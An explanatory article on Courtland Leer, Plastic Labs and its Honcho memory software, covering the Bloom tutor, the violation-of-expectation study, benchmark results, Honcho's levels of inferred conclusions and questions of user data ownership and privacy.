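# Courtland Leer and Honcho: user-owned models of people for AI agents

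## Who Courtland Leer is, and why Plastic Labs says applications need a lasting model of each user

Courtland Leer is a co-founder of Plastic Labs, a small New York company that develops Honcho, open-source software that gives AI applications a lasting model of each user. This model, which the company calls a Representation, consists of what the user has said and what a language model has inferred from it. Leer and his colleagues argue that every AI application needs such a model, and that users should own theirs and carry it from one application to the next. They also argue that AI systems should follow the values of the individuals they serve more than a single standard that developers set.

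Leer came to this work from education and philosophy, according to Middle Tech (2025), a newsletter and podcast that interviewed him. *Investing in Plastic Labs* (Barabander and Gorman, 2025), an announcement from the venture fund Variant, lists him as chief operating officer, Vince Trost as chief executive and Vineeth Voruganti as chief technology officer. Variant's *Portfolio Careers* page dates the company to 2023. The founders' own account implies that they were already working together, on a rather different problem, before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

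### From a tutor to Honcho

Plastic Labs described its origins in the post that launched Honcho on 18 January 2024. The group began by asking whether distributed ledgers, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, could improve the incentives in education. ChatGPT led the group to change its plan. The founders, some of whom had taught, disagreed with commentators who were declaring tutoring a solved problem. They wrote that a language model gave every student essentially the same experience, and that most educational products built on one made things worse by forcing the model to follow a script.

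Their alternative was an AI tutor called Bloom. The version they open-sourced in June 2023 coached people through reading and writing on the chat platform Discord. Bloom called the language model twice for each student message. The first call produced a private "thought" about the student's goals, state of mind and grasp of the text, and the second used it to write the reply. Ten days later the team removed most of the teaching instructions and limited the first call to guessing the student's mental state and listing further information that would improve the guess. Honcho more or less started with that list, because software that keeps listing facts it lacks about a person needs somewhere to look them up.

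Bloom ran free of charge for nine months and had thousands of users. The company called it "remarkably effective" but gave no test scores and no comparison with students who had used something else. Investors Barabander and Gorman write that Bloom's students "weren't learning effectively" because the application did not understand who they were. In the launch post, the company also says that Bloom "didn't know enough about each student" until the team added a way to gather and use more information. It says learning outcomes then improved, but gives no figures. The team did measure, in a 2023 paper that Leer co-wrote, how well the software predicted a student's next message, but a tutor could get better at that without teaching anyone anything. Bloom explains how the founders came to believe that applications need a lasting model of each user, but it is weak evidence that such a model improves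 teaching.

They took the conviction to a start-up programme run by the investment firm Betaworks, spent the programme on research, and left with a new business. In its review of the year, Plastic Labs (2024) wrote, "We started as an edtech company and ended as anything but." The company has since suspended Bloom (Plastic Labs, 2026).

The new product's name, Honcho, came from Leer's reading of Vernor Vinge's novel *Rainbows End*. In the novel, people are flooded with data and maintain several identities at once, and an intelligence operation needs a "Local Honcho" (from the Japanese *hanchō*, squad leader), a capable operator on the spot who coordinates its many agents. Plastic Labs saw the same need in everyday use of AI, where a person with dozens of applications should not have to explain themselves to each one and wants a single trusted source to do it for them. The company proposed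 giving this job to a language model, whereas Vinge gave it to humans because artificial intelligence had largely failed in his fictional world.

The January 2024 software did much less than that. It stored an application's data by user and handled several conversations at once. The company described it as an open-source version of OpenAI's Assistants API, a toolkit for building chatbots. Later releases added the reasoning about people.

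### Why a language model starts from nothing

A language model is a fixed mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Using the model does not change it. Engineers call such a system stateless, and the launch post puts it more bluntly: "They don't remember shit about you." When a chatbot appears to recall what someone typed five minutes ago, the application has sent the whole conversation again along with the new message. If the application leaves out the earlier part, the model has no access to it.

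Everything the model works from must therefore fit into its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. According to an explainer from the University of New Mexico, the window has to hold the developer's instructions, any stored memory, the conversation so far, retrieved documents, the new message, and the reply. By the end of 2025, windows of 200,000 tokens were common, and the largest held a million or more.

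The memory features of commercial chatbots work within this limit. Dobson (2026), in *Hypomnemata and the New Industrialization of Memory in GenAI*, describes them as selected summaries of earlier conversations that the application puts back into the context window, leaving the underlying model unchanged. Developers therefore have to decide where an application gets its user context, which is the information it has about a person when it produces a reply, and who or what selects the part that goes into the window.

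### The argument from a good summary

Plastic Labs' case for user context starts from the complaint that machine learning researchers build and rank models by their performance on general tasks. Its short December 2023 note, *Machine learning is fixated on task performance*, uses summarization as the example. Models summarize well on benchmarks, but the company says they do worse for an actual reader, because what matters in a text depends on who is reading.

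Suppose a patient and a shareholder each ask for a summary of the same drug trial. The patient wants to know the side effects and whether the trial included anyone her age. The shareholder wants to know if the result will satisfy a regulator. A model that receives only the trial report will instead pick out what a typical reader would, and its summary will score well on a benchmark that compares summaries with one reference text. The launch post makes the same point about lessons. Bloom had plenty of subject knowledge, but good tutors also know the pupil's history, beliefs, hopes and fears.

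The company's case depends on users often not supplying this kind of context themselves, even though the patient could say in one sentence of her prompt that she is a patient. The best support for this is in the early posts about Bloom. Students, the team wrote, are often the last to understand what they ought to be doing, and spelling out every preference in advance is tiresome. A good teacher works these things out along the way and remembers them the next week. Because the model is stateless, an application that does the same has to store what it learns outside the model, for longer than one conversation.

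Barabander and Gorman add that a log of old chats captures a person's interactions but gives little insight into the person. Their example of such an insight is that someone learns best through analogies. An application might infer this from thirty exchanges even though it appears in none of them. Since every developer faces the same task, they would do better to share a tool for it than to each build a bad one.

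Each step of the argument is plausible, but each applies to fewer cases than the one before. Many requests have nearly the same answer whoever asks, and customers of a purely transactional service may want nothing more. Plastic Labs answered that objection in two ways in March 2024. It said that even simple exchanges have a context, so an application that fits a person's preferences will save them time. It also said that an application that ignores those preferences will lose out to one that respects them, or to general-purpose models as they improve. The second answer is awkward for the company, because if the real rivals are general assistants with memory, a small application may lose to them even if it uses Honcho.

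Plastic Labs' short answer to "why personalize?" was that people like it, and it pointed to recommendation algorithms, which retain billions of users. Two months earlier, its launch post had described prediction algorithms as "phenomenal at hacking attention". That description weakens the argument, because if people can keep using a personalized product that does not serve them, their continued use is weak evidence that they like it, let alone that it helps them.

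### Whether longer windows and built-in memory settle the matter

In May 2024, when context windows were growing fast, Plastic Labs argued in *Context window size doesn't solve personalization* that pasting a person's whole history into the prompt wouldn't be enough. However large the window, personal context still has to get into it from the person's head. The model then has to work out which parts matter to the reply at hand: "If everything is important, nothing is important." The company proposed addressing both problems by imitating how people get to know each other. It added that larger windows were still very useful.

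The point about the person's head is true of a context window of any size, and in 2024 it also described a gap in the products. OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT that February. Notes on a conference talk (AI Engineer, 2026) describe the first version as a list of facts, such as that the user is vegetarian, which went into the window of every conversation. It picked up some details by itself, but according to IT之家's *OpenAI升级ChatGPT记忆系统* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system's history, it depended mainly on users asking it to remember things. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called Dreaming, which goes through past chats and selects what seems relevant without being asked. In June 2026 OpenAI rebuilt the whole memory system on that process. *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the new version also revises memories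 as time passes, and that OpenAI was giving it to paying users in the United States first, with free users to follow within weeks. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, also takes notes on its users' preferences and feedback (Hornstein, *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*).

In 2024, Honcho stood out by gathering user context in the background. By 2026, the big assistants do this too, which leaves Plastic Labs with two narrower claims. The first is that chats with an assistant show only part of a person, and a list of preferences may miss what a careful reader would infer from those chats. First Person Labs, the new company Hornstein writes about, is betting on something similar, but its founders' bet is not a measurement. The second claim is that ChatGPT's memory is useful only within ChatGPT. Plastic Labs warned in February 2024 that large firms would keep user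 profiles inside their own products, and the developer of an independent tutor gains nothing from a profile that OpenAI holds. This is a serious complaint, but it is about who controls the data and has little to do with the size of a model's context window.

In December 2025 Plastic Labs tested models on LongMem S, a set of 500 questions, each with about 115,000 tokens of chat history in which one or a few messages contain the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, answered 62.6% correctly when it received the full history and 89.2% when it received only the relevant sessions. Both versions contained the necessary text, but the irrelevant text in the full history lowered accuracy by almost 27 percentage points, a small example of the 2024 argument about selection.

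Google's much stronger Gemini 3 Pro, however, scored 92.0% on the full histories without Honcho and 92.6% with it, a difference Plastic Labs acknowledged was unimpressive. The best models of a year ago had therefore nearly solved the problem for histories of this length, and newer models are unlikely to do worse. Plastic Labs rightly concluded that a memory product now has to show an advantage on histories too long for any model's context window, or on cost.

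Such histories are not unusual. Plastic Labs estimates that someone who chats regularly with an assistant can produce 250,000 tokens in a few days, which would fill a million-token window within weeks. After that, a system such as OpenAI's background process or Honcho has to select what to keep. Long windows have removed the need for memory only when a user's history is short.

LongMem is also an easy test of selection, because each question specifies what to look for. When a model summarizes a drug trial, nobody tells it which of the reader's thousand earlier remarks should shape the summary. The May 2024 post was about this harder judgement, and the company accepts that the memory benchmarks do not test it.

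### Why a language model might suit the job

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and feelings to someone else. Researchers usually test for it with short stories. In one from the company's experiments, Paxton, who hates socks, and Anderson, who loves them, find a box of socks in a closet. Anderson leaves, and Paxton throws the socks in the trash. The question is where Anderson thinks the socks are. Answering "in the box" requires keeping track of a belief that no longer matches the facts.

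In February 2024 Plastic Labs argued that language models are likely to be good at this because they learn from an enormous body of human writing, much of which consists of people reasoning about other people. Novels, gossip, philosophy and forum arguments all deal with what people want or are about to do. A system that learns to predict such text well may have to learn some of the reasoning behind it. The company adds that people who read more tend to have better theory of mind. This is weaker evidence, because people who are good at understanding others may also be more likely to enjoy novels.

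The argument that models can read minds is about a general skill. Plastic Labs says a model trained this way simulates how "any person" might continue a text, which is the same fault it finds with generic summaries. The model needs information about a particular person to help that person, so the argument is also a reason to store user context.

The published evidence the company relied on was mixed. Its 2023 paper cites Michal Kosinski, who found that OpenAI's GPT models could pass tests from developmental psychology, and Tomer Ullman, who found that trivial changes to the tests' stories made models fail. In February 2024, another group released OpenToM, a benchmark whose characters have personalities and motives. The group reported that models did well on questions about where objects were but fell short on questions about what characters felt. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.94 out of 1 on the easiest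 location questions and 0.58 on questions about characters' attitudes.

Plastic Labs disputed the pessimistic reading. It used an automatic method to find worked examples for the prompt of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller and cheaper model, and announced that the result significantly outperformed every model tested. But by its own figures, the score on attitudes rose from 0.45 to 0.56, still just below GPT-4 Turbo. With the examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo beat GPT-4 Turbo on one of seven question types, which asked where one character believes another thinks an object is. It did worse than before on a simpler location question. The team could not explain why the examples helped.

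All of these models are now several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence of what the models of 2026 can do. The company had a better objection to the tests. A product is used by real people over many turns, with stored information and several passes of reasoning, and it seldom has to answer a single question about an invented character.

Plastic Labs found that predicting a user's exact words was very hard and not much use. It recommended broad guesses about mood, beliefs and desires instead, partly because a broader guess is more likely to contain something right. Horoscopes have the same advantage, and the launch post compares language models to horoscope writers, who are good at general statements that feel personal. Users can therefore feel understood whether or not the software has understood them. Testing its understanding requires checking its guesses against what the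 user later says, and seeing whether they are more accurate than those of a model with no record of that user.

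## How Honcho builds a model of a person, and how well it works

In *Violation of Expectation via Metacognitive Prompting Reduces Theory of Mind Prediction Error*, Leer, Trost and Voruganti (2023) ran roughly that check on Bloom's students. Violation of expectation is a learning mechanism that psychologists study in infants, who learn when the world differs from what they expected. The founders had a language model learn about a person in the same way. The model predicted what she would say next, and the software recorded what the model learned from its errors.

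### Learning from wrong guesses

Suppose a student is planning an essay on *Hamlet*. Before she types anything, GPT-4 writes a private note with its reasoning about her state of mind, some likely next messages, such as a request for a thesis, and a list of facts that would improve its guess. The software uses the list to search a database of facts from her earlier sessions, and GPT-4 revises its guess based on the results.

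The student instead says that Hamlet is lazy and that she can prove it. GPT-4 compares this with its prediction and describes how the prediction failed. It then turns the failure into a fact about her, perhaps that she likes to commit to a claim before looking for evidence. The software checks that the fact is not a duplicate and stores it for later searches. The student never fills in a form or answers a question about herself.

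To test the loop, Leer and colleagues ran two versions of Bloom side by side on its website. One used the full loop, and the other predicted each message from the conversation alone. They kept conversations of at least three turns, which left 59 with the loop (329 messages) and 55 without it (637 messages). GPT-4 both made the predictions and graded them on a five-point scale from "very" accurate to "wrong".

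With the loop, the share of predictions graded "wrong" fell from 42.7% to 33.1%. The share graded "somewhat" accurate nearly doubled, from 12.1% to 23.7%, though the paper's text gives the increase as 51%. The share graded "very" accurate fell from 15.1% to 10.6%. The team then dropped the neutral grades and grouped the rest into good and bad. Of these, 36% were good with the loop and 28% without. A chi-square test of the difference gave 5.97. If the loop made no difference, a result that large would turn up about 1.5% of the time.

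That figure is too favorable, because the test treats all 927 graded messages as independent when they come from 114 conversations. Messages from one student on one topic tend to be similarly easy or hard to predict. Conversations with the loop were also shorter, at about six recorded messages instead of about twelve, which the team thinks is partly because the loop made Bloom slower. If early messages are easier to predict than late ones, this difference would make the loop look better than it is.

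The loop produced fewer bad misses and fewer direct hits, which the team calls smoothing and counts as an improvement. A model that had merely become vaguer would produce the same pattern, since vague guesses are hard to mark as either wrong or exactly right. The version without the loop also lacked the extra revision step, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of stored facts from the effect of revising the guess. A third version that revised its guess without the stored facts would have helped. The team calls GPT-4's grading of its own predictions naive and asks for human labels in future work.

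LangChain packaged the method as the *Violation of Expectations Chain* for developers who use its software library. A survey, *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), cites the paper as a demonstration that such prompting reduces prediction error, but neither the survey nor LangChain's chain is a replication of that result.

### From users to peers

Honcho began as a place to store the results of this kind of reasoning. In an early guide, Plastic Labs described a store where each user had sessions, each session had messages, and developers could attach a model's private inferences as "metamessages". Facts about a user went into a searchable collection. The guide also introduced the Dialectic API, which lets an application ask Honcho about a person in ordinary language, for example "What are the user's interests?"

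This design was built for one human talking to one assistant, but developers soon wanted other kinds of conversation. If two AI agents, Alice and Bob, talked to each other, the developer had to set up one application for Alice with Bob as the user and another for Bob with Alice as the user, then store every conversation twice. A third agent could not easily join. In August 2025 Plastic Labs replaced users with peers, which are any participants Honcho models, human or AI. A session can now include any number of peers.

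The change also lets a developer limit what each peer knows about the others. In the company's example, from the board game Diplomacy, Alice tells Bob and Charlie that she will be peaceful, then tells Bob privately that she plans to attack Charlie. If the developer has turned on separate perspectives, Charlie's model of Alice contains only what Charlie heard, so an application querying that model about whether Charlie can trust her should get a yes. The answer would reflect what Charlie has reason to believe rather than what Alice actually plans, which is the distinction that the story about the socks was meant to test.

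### What happens to a message

Plastic Labs (2026) announced the third major version of Honcho in January, and the changelog has since reached at least 3.6. An example from the company helps show how Honcho works. Erin, an office worker, tells a colleague that she started running about three years ago, when her doctor mentioned her cholesterol was a bit high, and that she is training for a half-marathon in October. In the version used here, she types this to an AI running coach instead.

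Honcho stores the message and puts a reasoning task in a queue, so the coach can reply without waiting. A component called the Deriver then picks up the task and writes short conclusions about Erin, such as that she is training for a half-marathon. Another component, the Summarizer, periodically condenses the conversation. A third, the Dreamer, occasionally reviews the stored conclusions, removes redundant ones and looks for patterns across many messages. The company calls this dreaming, partly because it can run at night, when users are inactive and computing is cheaper.

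The January announcement and Honcho's current documentation differ on which component does which reasoning. In the announcement, the first stage captured only explicit statements, and dreaming drew every further conclusion, including guesses at why a person behaved as they did. In the documentation, the Deriver makes certain deductions, the Dreamer finds patterns, and guessing at a person's reasons is still in development. The documentation is newer, so that ability is probably less finished than the announcement suggested.

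The coach can get information about Erin in two ways. A quick request is free, takes about a fifth of a second and returns the context that Honcho rates most relevant. For harder questions, the coach can use the chat endpoint, formerly called the Dialectic API. An agent searches everything stored about Erin, reads the results and searches again until it can answer. At launch, developers could choose among five levels of effort, priced from a tenth of a cent to 50 cents a question. The previous version followed a fixed search procedure, and the company considers the switch to an agent the most important change behind its benchmark results.

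Outside developers can add Honcho to agents that already have some memory. For example, the Hermes agent keeps its own notes on the user in text files, and Nous Research's *Honcho Memory* describes a plug-in that adds automatic reasoning about past conversations.

No step in this documented process predicts Erin's next message. In August 2025, Plastic Labs explained the change of approach by arguing that brains rely on prediction and surprise because careful thought is slow and tiring, whereas a language model can reason through every remark without fatigue. The company still describes a Representation as a set of predictions that improves through error, but Honcho now relies mostly on formal logic. The 2023 experiment therefore tested a predecessor of the current software.

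### Erin and the four levels of certainty

The logic sorts conclusions into four levels. Explicit conclusions restate what someone said, and deductive ones must be true if the explicit ones are. Inductive conclusions generalize from several others, and abductive ones are likely explanations for behaviour. Each conclusion must list its premises, and a more speculative conclusion may rest on a more certain one, but not the reverse.

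The company illustrated the levels with two short chats. In the first, at the office on a Monday, Erin mentions that her daughter's soccer team won on Saturday, that they celebrated with ice cream, and that on Sunday she got up early for her "usual run before church". In the second, on Thursday, she turns down a burger because she has brought a salad and is trying to eat lighter during the week. She also says she will miss book club because of parent-teacher conferences, but that she finished the book on her morning run.

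Many of the conclusions are sound. It follows that Erin has a daughter and is a parent, and two morning runs plus the word "usual" support the claim that she often runs in the mornings. Others do not earn their label:

- "Erin goes to church on Sundays" appears as explicit, though she mentioned one Sunday. The inductive list then includes "Erin regularly attends church", so nearly the same claim has two different levels of certainty.
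- "Erin reads books" appears as deductive, but someone who finishes a book while running has probably listened to it.
- "Erin works in an office environment" is also deductive, and rests on where the chat took place. A visitor could have had the same conversation.
- "Erin values her health proactively" is abductive, and cites as evidence that she took up running after a warning from her doctor, which is closer to the opposite.
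- "Erin probably has a growth mindset" refers to the belief that people can develop their abilities through effort. Erin said nothing about that.

Mistakes at the bottom do more harm than mistakes near the top, because the rule about premises lets everything above build on them as though they were certain, whereas an application can treat a guess near the top as a guess. The abductive conclusions also tend to be flattering. They describe Erin as healthy, organized, curious and involved in her community, but she might equally be anxious about her heart, or have a husband who plans the meals. This is the horoscope problem again, since a list of compliments is easy to agree with.

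Two conversations at work were also enough to record that Erin goes to church and has had high cholesterol, both of which she mentioned in passing to people she knew.

Plastic Labs knew that loose labels were a problem, so it built a model called Neuromancer XR for the first two levels by further training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 10,000 hand-curated examples. One fault of the original Qwen was that it labeled speculation as deduction, such as the guess that a woman asking about pets was probably looking for reassurance. With Neuromancer XR extracting the conclusions, Honcho answered 86.9% of questions correctly on LoCoMo, a test of memory for conversations. It scored 80.0% with Claude 4 Sonnet in that role and 69.6% with the original Qwen. The company wrote its grading instructions to suit Honcho, accepting long answers and some that disagreed with the official one. All three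 models had the same grader, so the scores are useful for comparing them but not much use for comparing Honcho with rival products.

### What the memory benchmarks measure

In December 2025 Plastic Labs published results on three benchmarks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer the questions and Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to process the histories. It chose public models to let others reproduce the runs, so the scores do not measure Neuromancer. LoCoMo and LongMem count correct answers. BEAM, released that October, scores each answer from 0 to 1 and averages the scores.

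| Benchmark | Approximate history, in tokens | Haiku alone | Haiku with Honcho | Dreaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 16,000 | 83.9% | 89.9% | on |
| LongMem S | 115,000 | 62.6% | 90.4% | off |
| LongMem M (98 questions) | over 1 million | too long | 88.8% | off |
| BEAM 100K | 100,000 | 0.53 | 0.630 | on |
| BEAM 500K | 500,000 | too long | 0.649 | off |
| BEAM 1M | 1 million | too long | 0.631 | off |
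| BEAM 10M | 10 million | too long | 0.406 | off |

The gain on LongMem S is large for Haiku but tiny for Gemini 3 Pro. The better argument for using Honcho with a strong model is cost. Feeding all the LongMem S histories to Gemini 3 Pro cost about $115, and the company puts the same job with Honcho at $47.15. The saving depends on the length of the history, because below about 50,000 tokens Honcho's searches can use as much text as the whole history contains.

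LongMem M shows that Honcho can find a few relevant messages among more than a million tokens with little loss of accuracy. BEAM at 10 million tokens is harder, and Honcho scored 0.406 there, compared with 0.266 for the best system in the benchmark's own paper. Part of that lead may come from using a newer model. On the 100,000-token version, Haiku scored 0.53 with no memory system, well above the paper's best score of 0.358, so a newer model accounts for much of the gap at that length. The same comparison can't be made at 10 million tokens, because no model's context window is that large. Honcho's improvement on Haiku's score at 100,000 tokens, from 0.53 to 0.63, is clearer evidence of what Honcho adds.

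Dreaming was off for every test with a history longer than 100,000 tokens, so those scores don't show whether the background reasoning that the company presents as Honcho's main difference from a store of facts helps. They are good evidence that Honcho extracts facts well and that its agent searches them well. Running each test with and without dreaming, and changing nothing else, would measure what dreaming adds.

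Plastic Labs also acknowledges that all three benchmarks contain ambiguous questions and some wrong answers, and that the grades language models give can change with small differences in wording. Honcho did worst on questions about time, scoring 77.1% on that part of LoCoMo, and the company notes that users often ask such questions when they try out an agent's memory.

Nobody outside the company appears to have published a test of Honcho. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) compares its own system with eight that it calls the strongest publicly reported, and Honcho is not among them. *Evaluating Memanto on DolphinBench for AI Agents* (2026) lists Honcho as an available memory system and describes newer benchmarks that give an agent work to do. In one of them, MemoryArena, later tasks depend on earlier sessions. Scores on these benchmarks would be better evidence of Honcho's value than another point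 on LongMem, because the agent has to notice for itself that something it learned earlier is relevant.

### Recalling facts and understanding a person

A system could answer every LongMem question and still be unable to predict what Erin would like for her birthday. Plastic Labs wants Honcho to answer questions such as what a person wants and what would surprise them, and acknowledges, "Benchmarks don't test for that." *Beyond Recall* (2026) similarly distinguishes retrieving what someone said from interpreting it. It examined four commercial memory systems, again not including Honcho, and found that three do not model interpretation at all.

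Plastic Labs came closest to testing understanding in early 2025, with *Can AI Models Predict What You'll Say Next*. The test used 123 snippets of conversation from the team's own Discord channels, each with six to ten messages between two people. A model had to pick the real next message from four options, so guessing would score 25%. In the published example, Leer suggests that people could train their Honcho by rewarding it when it acts as they would. The options for Trost's reply include a question about what "coherence" even means and a comparison of the idea to a Tamagotchi.

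Each model took the test with only the snippet and the options. It also took the test with added context, which was either the previous 50 or 100 messages or a one-paragraph personality profile that a cheaper model, Llama 3.3 70B, had written from those messages. Either kind of context helped nearly every model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at nearly 60% with the profile. For most models the profile worked at least as well as the raw messages despite being much shorter, but GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with the raw messages.

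With 123 snippets, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about nine points, so it is still far above chance. The harder problem is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet also wrote the three false options, and it may have picked the real message by style, as the one least like its own writing. Plastic Labs acknowledges this possibility but thinks the result is all the more notable because the model had to tell the real message from its own most convincing fakes. Doubt also comes from some models built for technical reasoning, which scored so far below the 25% expected from guessing that something must have consistently led them to choose the fakes. The company suspects that training for mathematics and code harms social judgement. The fakes may also have been more sensible replies than the real messages, which colleagues wrote quickly on Discord.

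Even without the problem of the fakes, it is unclear what the profile contributed. It came from the messages just before the snippet, so it could have given the model information about what the team was discussing that day as well as what Trost is like. The team could have checked by giving the model Leer's profile when the next message was Trost's. Accuracy would have dropped only if the model had been using something about Trost himself rather than the topic.

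## Who should own the model of you: privacy, portability and control

If a profile does capture something about a person, whoever keeps it has some power over that person. In February 2024, in the week OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT, Plastic Labs (2024) released an open-source imitation of the feature and argued that people should own their profiles and carry them between independent agents that respect their policies. The company predicted that OpenAI, Meta, Google and others would instead build "walled gardens", each sharing one profile of the user among its own agents but not with outside ones. Independent applications would lose out, and users would get another set of privacy settings without any real control.

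The commercial half of the argument came from Harrison Chase of LangChain. Chase cited Jeff Bezos's remark that early breweries did better to buy electricity than to generate it, because generating it didn't improve their beer. Chase argued that an agent's design does improve the product, so companies should be reluctant to let a single supplier control that design. Plastic Labs added that knowledge of the customer tailors the product to each person, and that developers will want control over that knowledge too. This is as good a reason to avoid depending on Plastic Labs as it is to avoid depending on OpenAI. Plastic Labs' best answer is that Honcho is open source, so developers can run it without the company.

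The prediction was about half right. ChatGPT's memory still serves ChatGPT, but users can download their conversations. Anthropic lets people import memories from other assistants into Claude as text and export Claude's the same way. This works without a shared network because a language model can read a profile written in plain language. A large company's product can also use outside memory, as Claude Code can through Honcho's plug-in. But a copied profile starts going out of date with the next conversation, and the developer of a small tutoring application would have to ask every student to export one. Exporting a copy also doesn't limit what OpenAI does with the original.

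### The Honcho network

In 2025 Plastic Labs opened early access to a hosted version of Honcho and announced $5.35 million in pre-seed funding. Variant, White Star Capital and Betaworks led the round, and Mozilla Ventures also invested. The next step would be a network where applications could share Representations while users kept "sovereign control and ownership" of theirs.

Suppose Erin, the runner in the company's example, signs up for a meal planner. The planner starts with no data about her (a cold start), so it has to ask a lot of questions or suggest generic recipes. With the network, it could learn from her other applications that she trains in the mornings and eats lightly during the week. Those applications could then use what the planner learned about her. The developer would save on onboarding, and a small company could compete with platforms that have years of data on their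 users.

Erin would control all this herself. Plastic Labs' *Announcing Honcho's Private Beta* proposed that people use ordinary language to write rules for sharing sensitive data. *A Simple Honcho Primer*, also from Plastic Labs, added that they could set these rules by chatting with their Honcho, which they would also use to sign in to applications. The data would be in a confidential computing environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator should be unable to read. Approved applications would run their queries there.

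Rules of this kind are harder to apply than to write. If Erin forbids sharing anything about her health, it is unclear whether the meal planner may know about her half-marathon, since she took up running after a warning about her cholesterol. Honcho's engineers have already met a version of this problem. The *Changelog* says that a query restricted to certain conversations returns only explicit conclusions, because the Dreamer may have drawn on any conversation to reach the others. A later feature, scopes, avoids this by copying the explicit facts from permitted conversations and reasoning over those alone. The network could build a separate scope for each application, but each application would then have a less complete model of Erin, whereas the company had promised to combine everything into a profile close to her whole identity.

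Plastic Labs tried out parts of the idea in Honcho Chat, an AI assistant that lets users search a sample of their own Representation. The company promised that users would ultimately be able to export the identity they built there to other applications. It also told them that once they share something, "it's not going away", which seems at odds with giving them control. Users could sell small programs, visual themes and custom assistant personalities on a marketplace where the only buyers were AI agents, which paid through a protocol called x402. They were not selling their own Representations. Another demo, Penny for Your Thoughts, which Plastic Labs describes as a market for personal expertise, came closer to paid personal data.

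The network still appears to be a plan. In January 2026, Plastic Labs wrote on *The Honcho Blog* (2026) that Honcho would "eventually" let new applications use Representations from other applications. In March, on its main blog, the company promised a shared layer "soon". By November, Honcho's home page advertised memory for agents and mentioned neither the network nor ownership by users. The page's line "It's your data" is addressed to developers.

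However, people can now connect their own tools. In July 2026 Plastic Labs described how someone can connect a chat companion, a coding agent and imports of their email and notes to one workspace, Honcho's container for a set of peers and conversations, so that all the tools use the same model of that person. Users have to set this up themselves because the plug-ins keep separate workspaces by default. Doing so ends the cold start for them, but a tutoring company and a meal planner with separate workspaces still share nothing.

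### Variant's plan for who owns the layer

Barabander and Gorman give two reasons why earlier attempts at a shared layer of user data failed. First, data from one service was of little use to another. For example, X's data on whom a person follows does not help LinkedIn work out their professional connections. Second, the first applications to join gained nothing, although the layer needed their data to get started. The investors think Honcho avoids the first problem because its conclusions are general. The student in their example, who learns best through analogies, would also benefit if an AI therapist used them. Honcho avoids the second problem because an application benefits from Honcho before any sharing begins.

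Applications could later opt in to the shared layer. Early contributors would receive part ownership of it through crypto and profit if it grew. The investors add that crypto would address fears that a central authority would extract the value or build competing products.

Users can still own their Representations under this arrangement, just as shareholders can own a bank without owning its deposits. But in Variant's account, the applications opt in and get paid. Users, whose conversations supply the data, get better service, but Variant doesn't mention giving them a share or a vote. Applications that own part of a data-sharing network also profit when more data is shared, so their developers have a reason to push users towards broad permissions.

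Honcho's investors say its waiting list included both sobriety coaches and e-commerce tools. A recovering drinker might be happy for a shop to know how they like things explained, but not what they told the coach. The general conclusions that make the layer useful can also be the most revealing, such as that a person buys impulsively when lonely. Ownership would mean little unless users could stop such conclusions from passing from the coach to the shop, even when the layer's owners would gain from sharing them.

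### What users control today

Owning a Representation could mean being able to see it, correct or delete it, move it elsewhere, or decide who may query it. In the hosted service, the developer who holds the account has nearly all of these powers.

Developers can browse peers in Honcho's dashboard and list the conclusions about each one. Since version 3.2.0, they can also see which earlier conclusions a conclusion is based on and what the chat endpoint read before answering a question. But Erin can see her own Representation only if the developer of her running coach builds a page for it, as Plastic Labs did in Honcho Chat.

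Correction is clumsier because developers have to delete a wrong conclusion and write a replacement. Honcho's list of functions from May 2026 includes creating and deleting conclusions, but not editing them. According to Honcho's *Deleting Data*, developers can delete a whole session or workspace, but not a peer or a single message. Deleting a session removes the explicit conclusions drawn from it but leaves the derived ones, which the documentation calls "the most common surprise". If Erin asks her coach to forget the conversation about her cholesterol, the developer can delete that session and still have a derived conclusion on file that she exercises for medical reasons.

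The developer can find and delete such conclusions one at a time, and Honcho's *Delete Conclusion* explains that this also removes the copy kept in the Representation's history. In one case, when a developer removes a session from a scope, Honcho already deletes the scope's derived conclusions that relied on that session. Doing the same for ordinary deletions would bring the product much closer to what users probably expect.

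Other memory systems have similar gaps. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a survey of 435 papers which found that the field pays more attention to accumulating memories than to governing or giving them up. It also cites a test in which the facts changed partway through. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, below the 0.31 scored by an agent with no memory. An outdated profile can therefore be worse than none, and a portable one would carry its errors into every application that used it.

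The May 2026 documentation has a guide for switching to Honcho from a competitor, Mem0, but lists no export function for moving a Representation out. A developer can still copy the messages and conclusions page by page. Plastic Labs' *Privacy Policy* (2025) lets individuals email the company to request a machine-readable copy of their personal data, or to ask for its deletion, which the company promises within 30 days. But Plastic Labs' *Honcho Terms of Service* make developers responsible for handling their users' privacy requests, so it is not obvious whom Erin should ask.

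The two documents are also vague about the conclusions Honcho draws from customer content, which are the most valuable part and what the company says people should own. The policy's category for customer content covers what developers and users send to Honcho, and the terms leave developers all rights in the content they provide, but neither passage mentions the conclusions.

A Representation that users could take with them would go further than European law requires. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to move personal data to another service, but only data they have "provided". Regulators' guidance says this includes data a service observes, such as a search history, but not data the service infers. Erin would therefore have a right to transfer her messages, but not the conclusion that she regularly goes to church. She would have a better claim to see that conclusion,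 because the separate right of access can cover inferences. California's privacy law counts inferences used to build a profile as personal information, so businesses large enough to be covered generally have to disclose them on request, in a portable format where feasible.

The developer also decides who may query the model. According to Honcho's *Create Key*, an access key can cover a workspace, a peer or a session. A developer could give Erin a key to her own peer, which would let her read the sessions she belongs to but not set up scopes, which require a key to the whole workspace. Until version 3.3.0, keys with an expiry date failed on every request, so a developer could not give an application access for, say, a month.

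Plastic Labs' policy also allows it to train non-public models on de-identified customer data. Its legal basis is "legitimate interests", which does not require consent. The company promises not to train public models on customer content unless the customer opts in.

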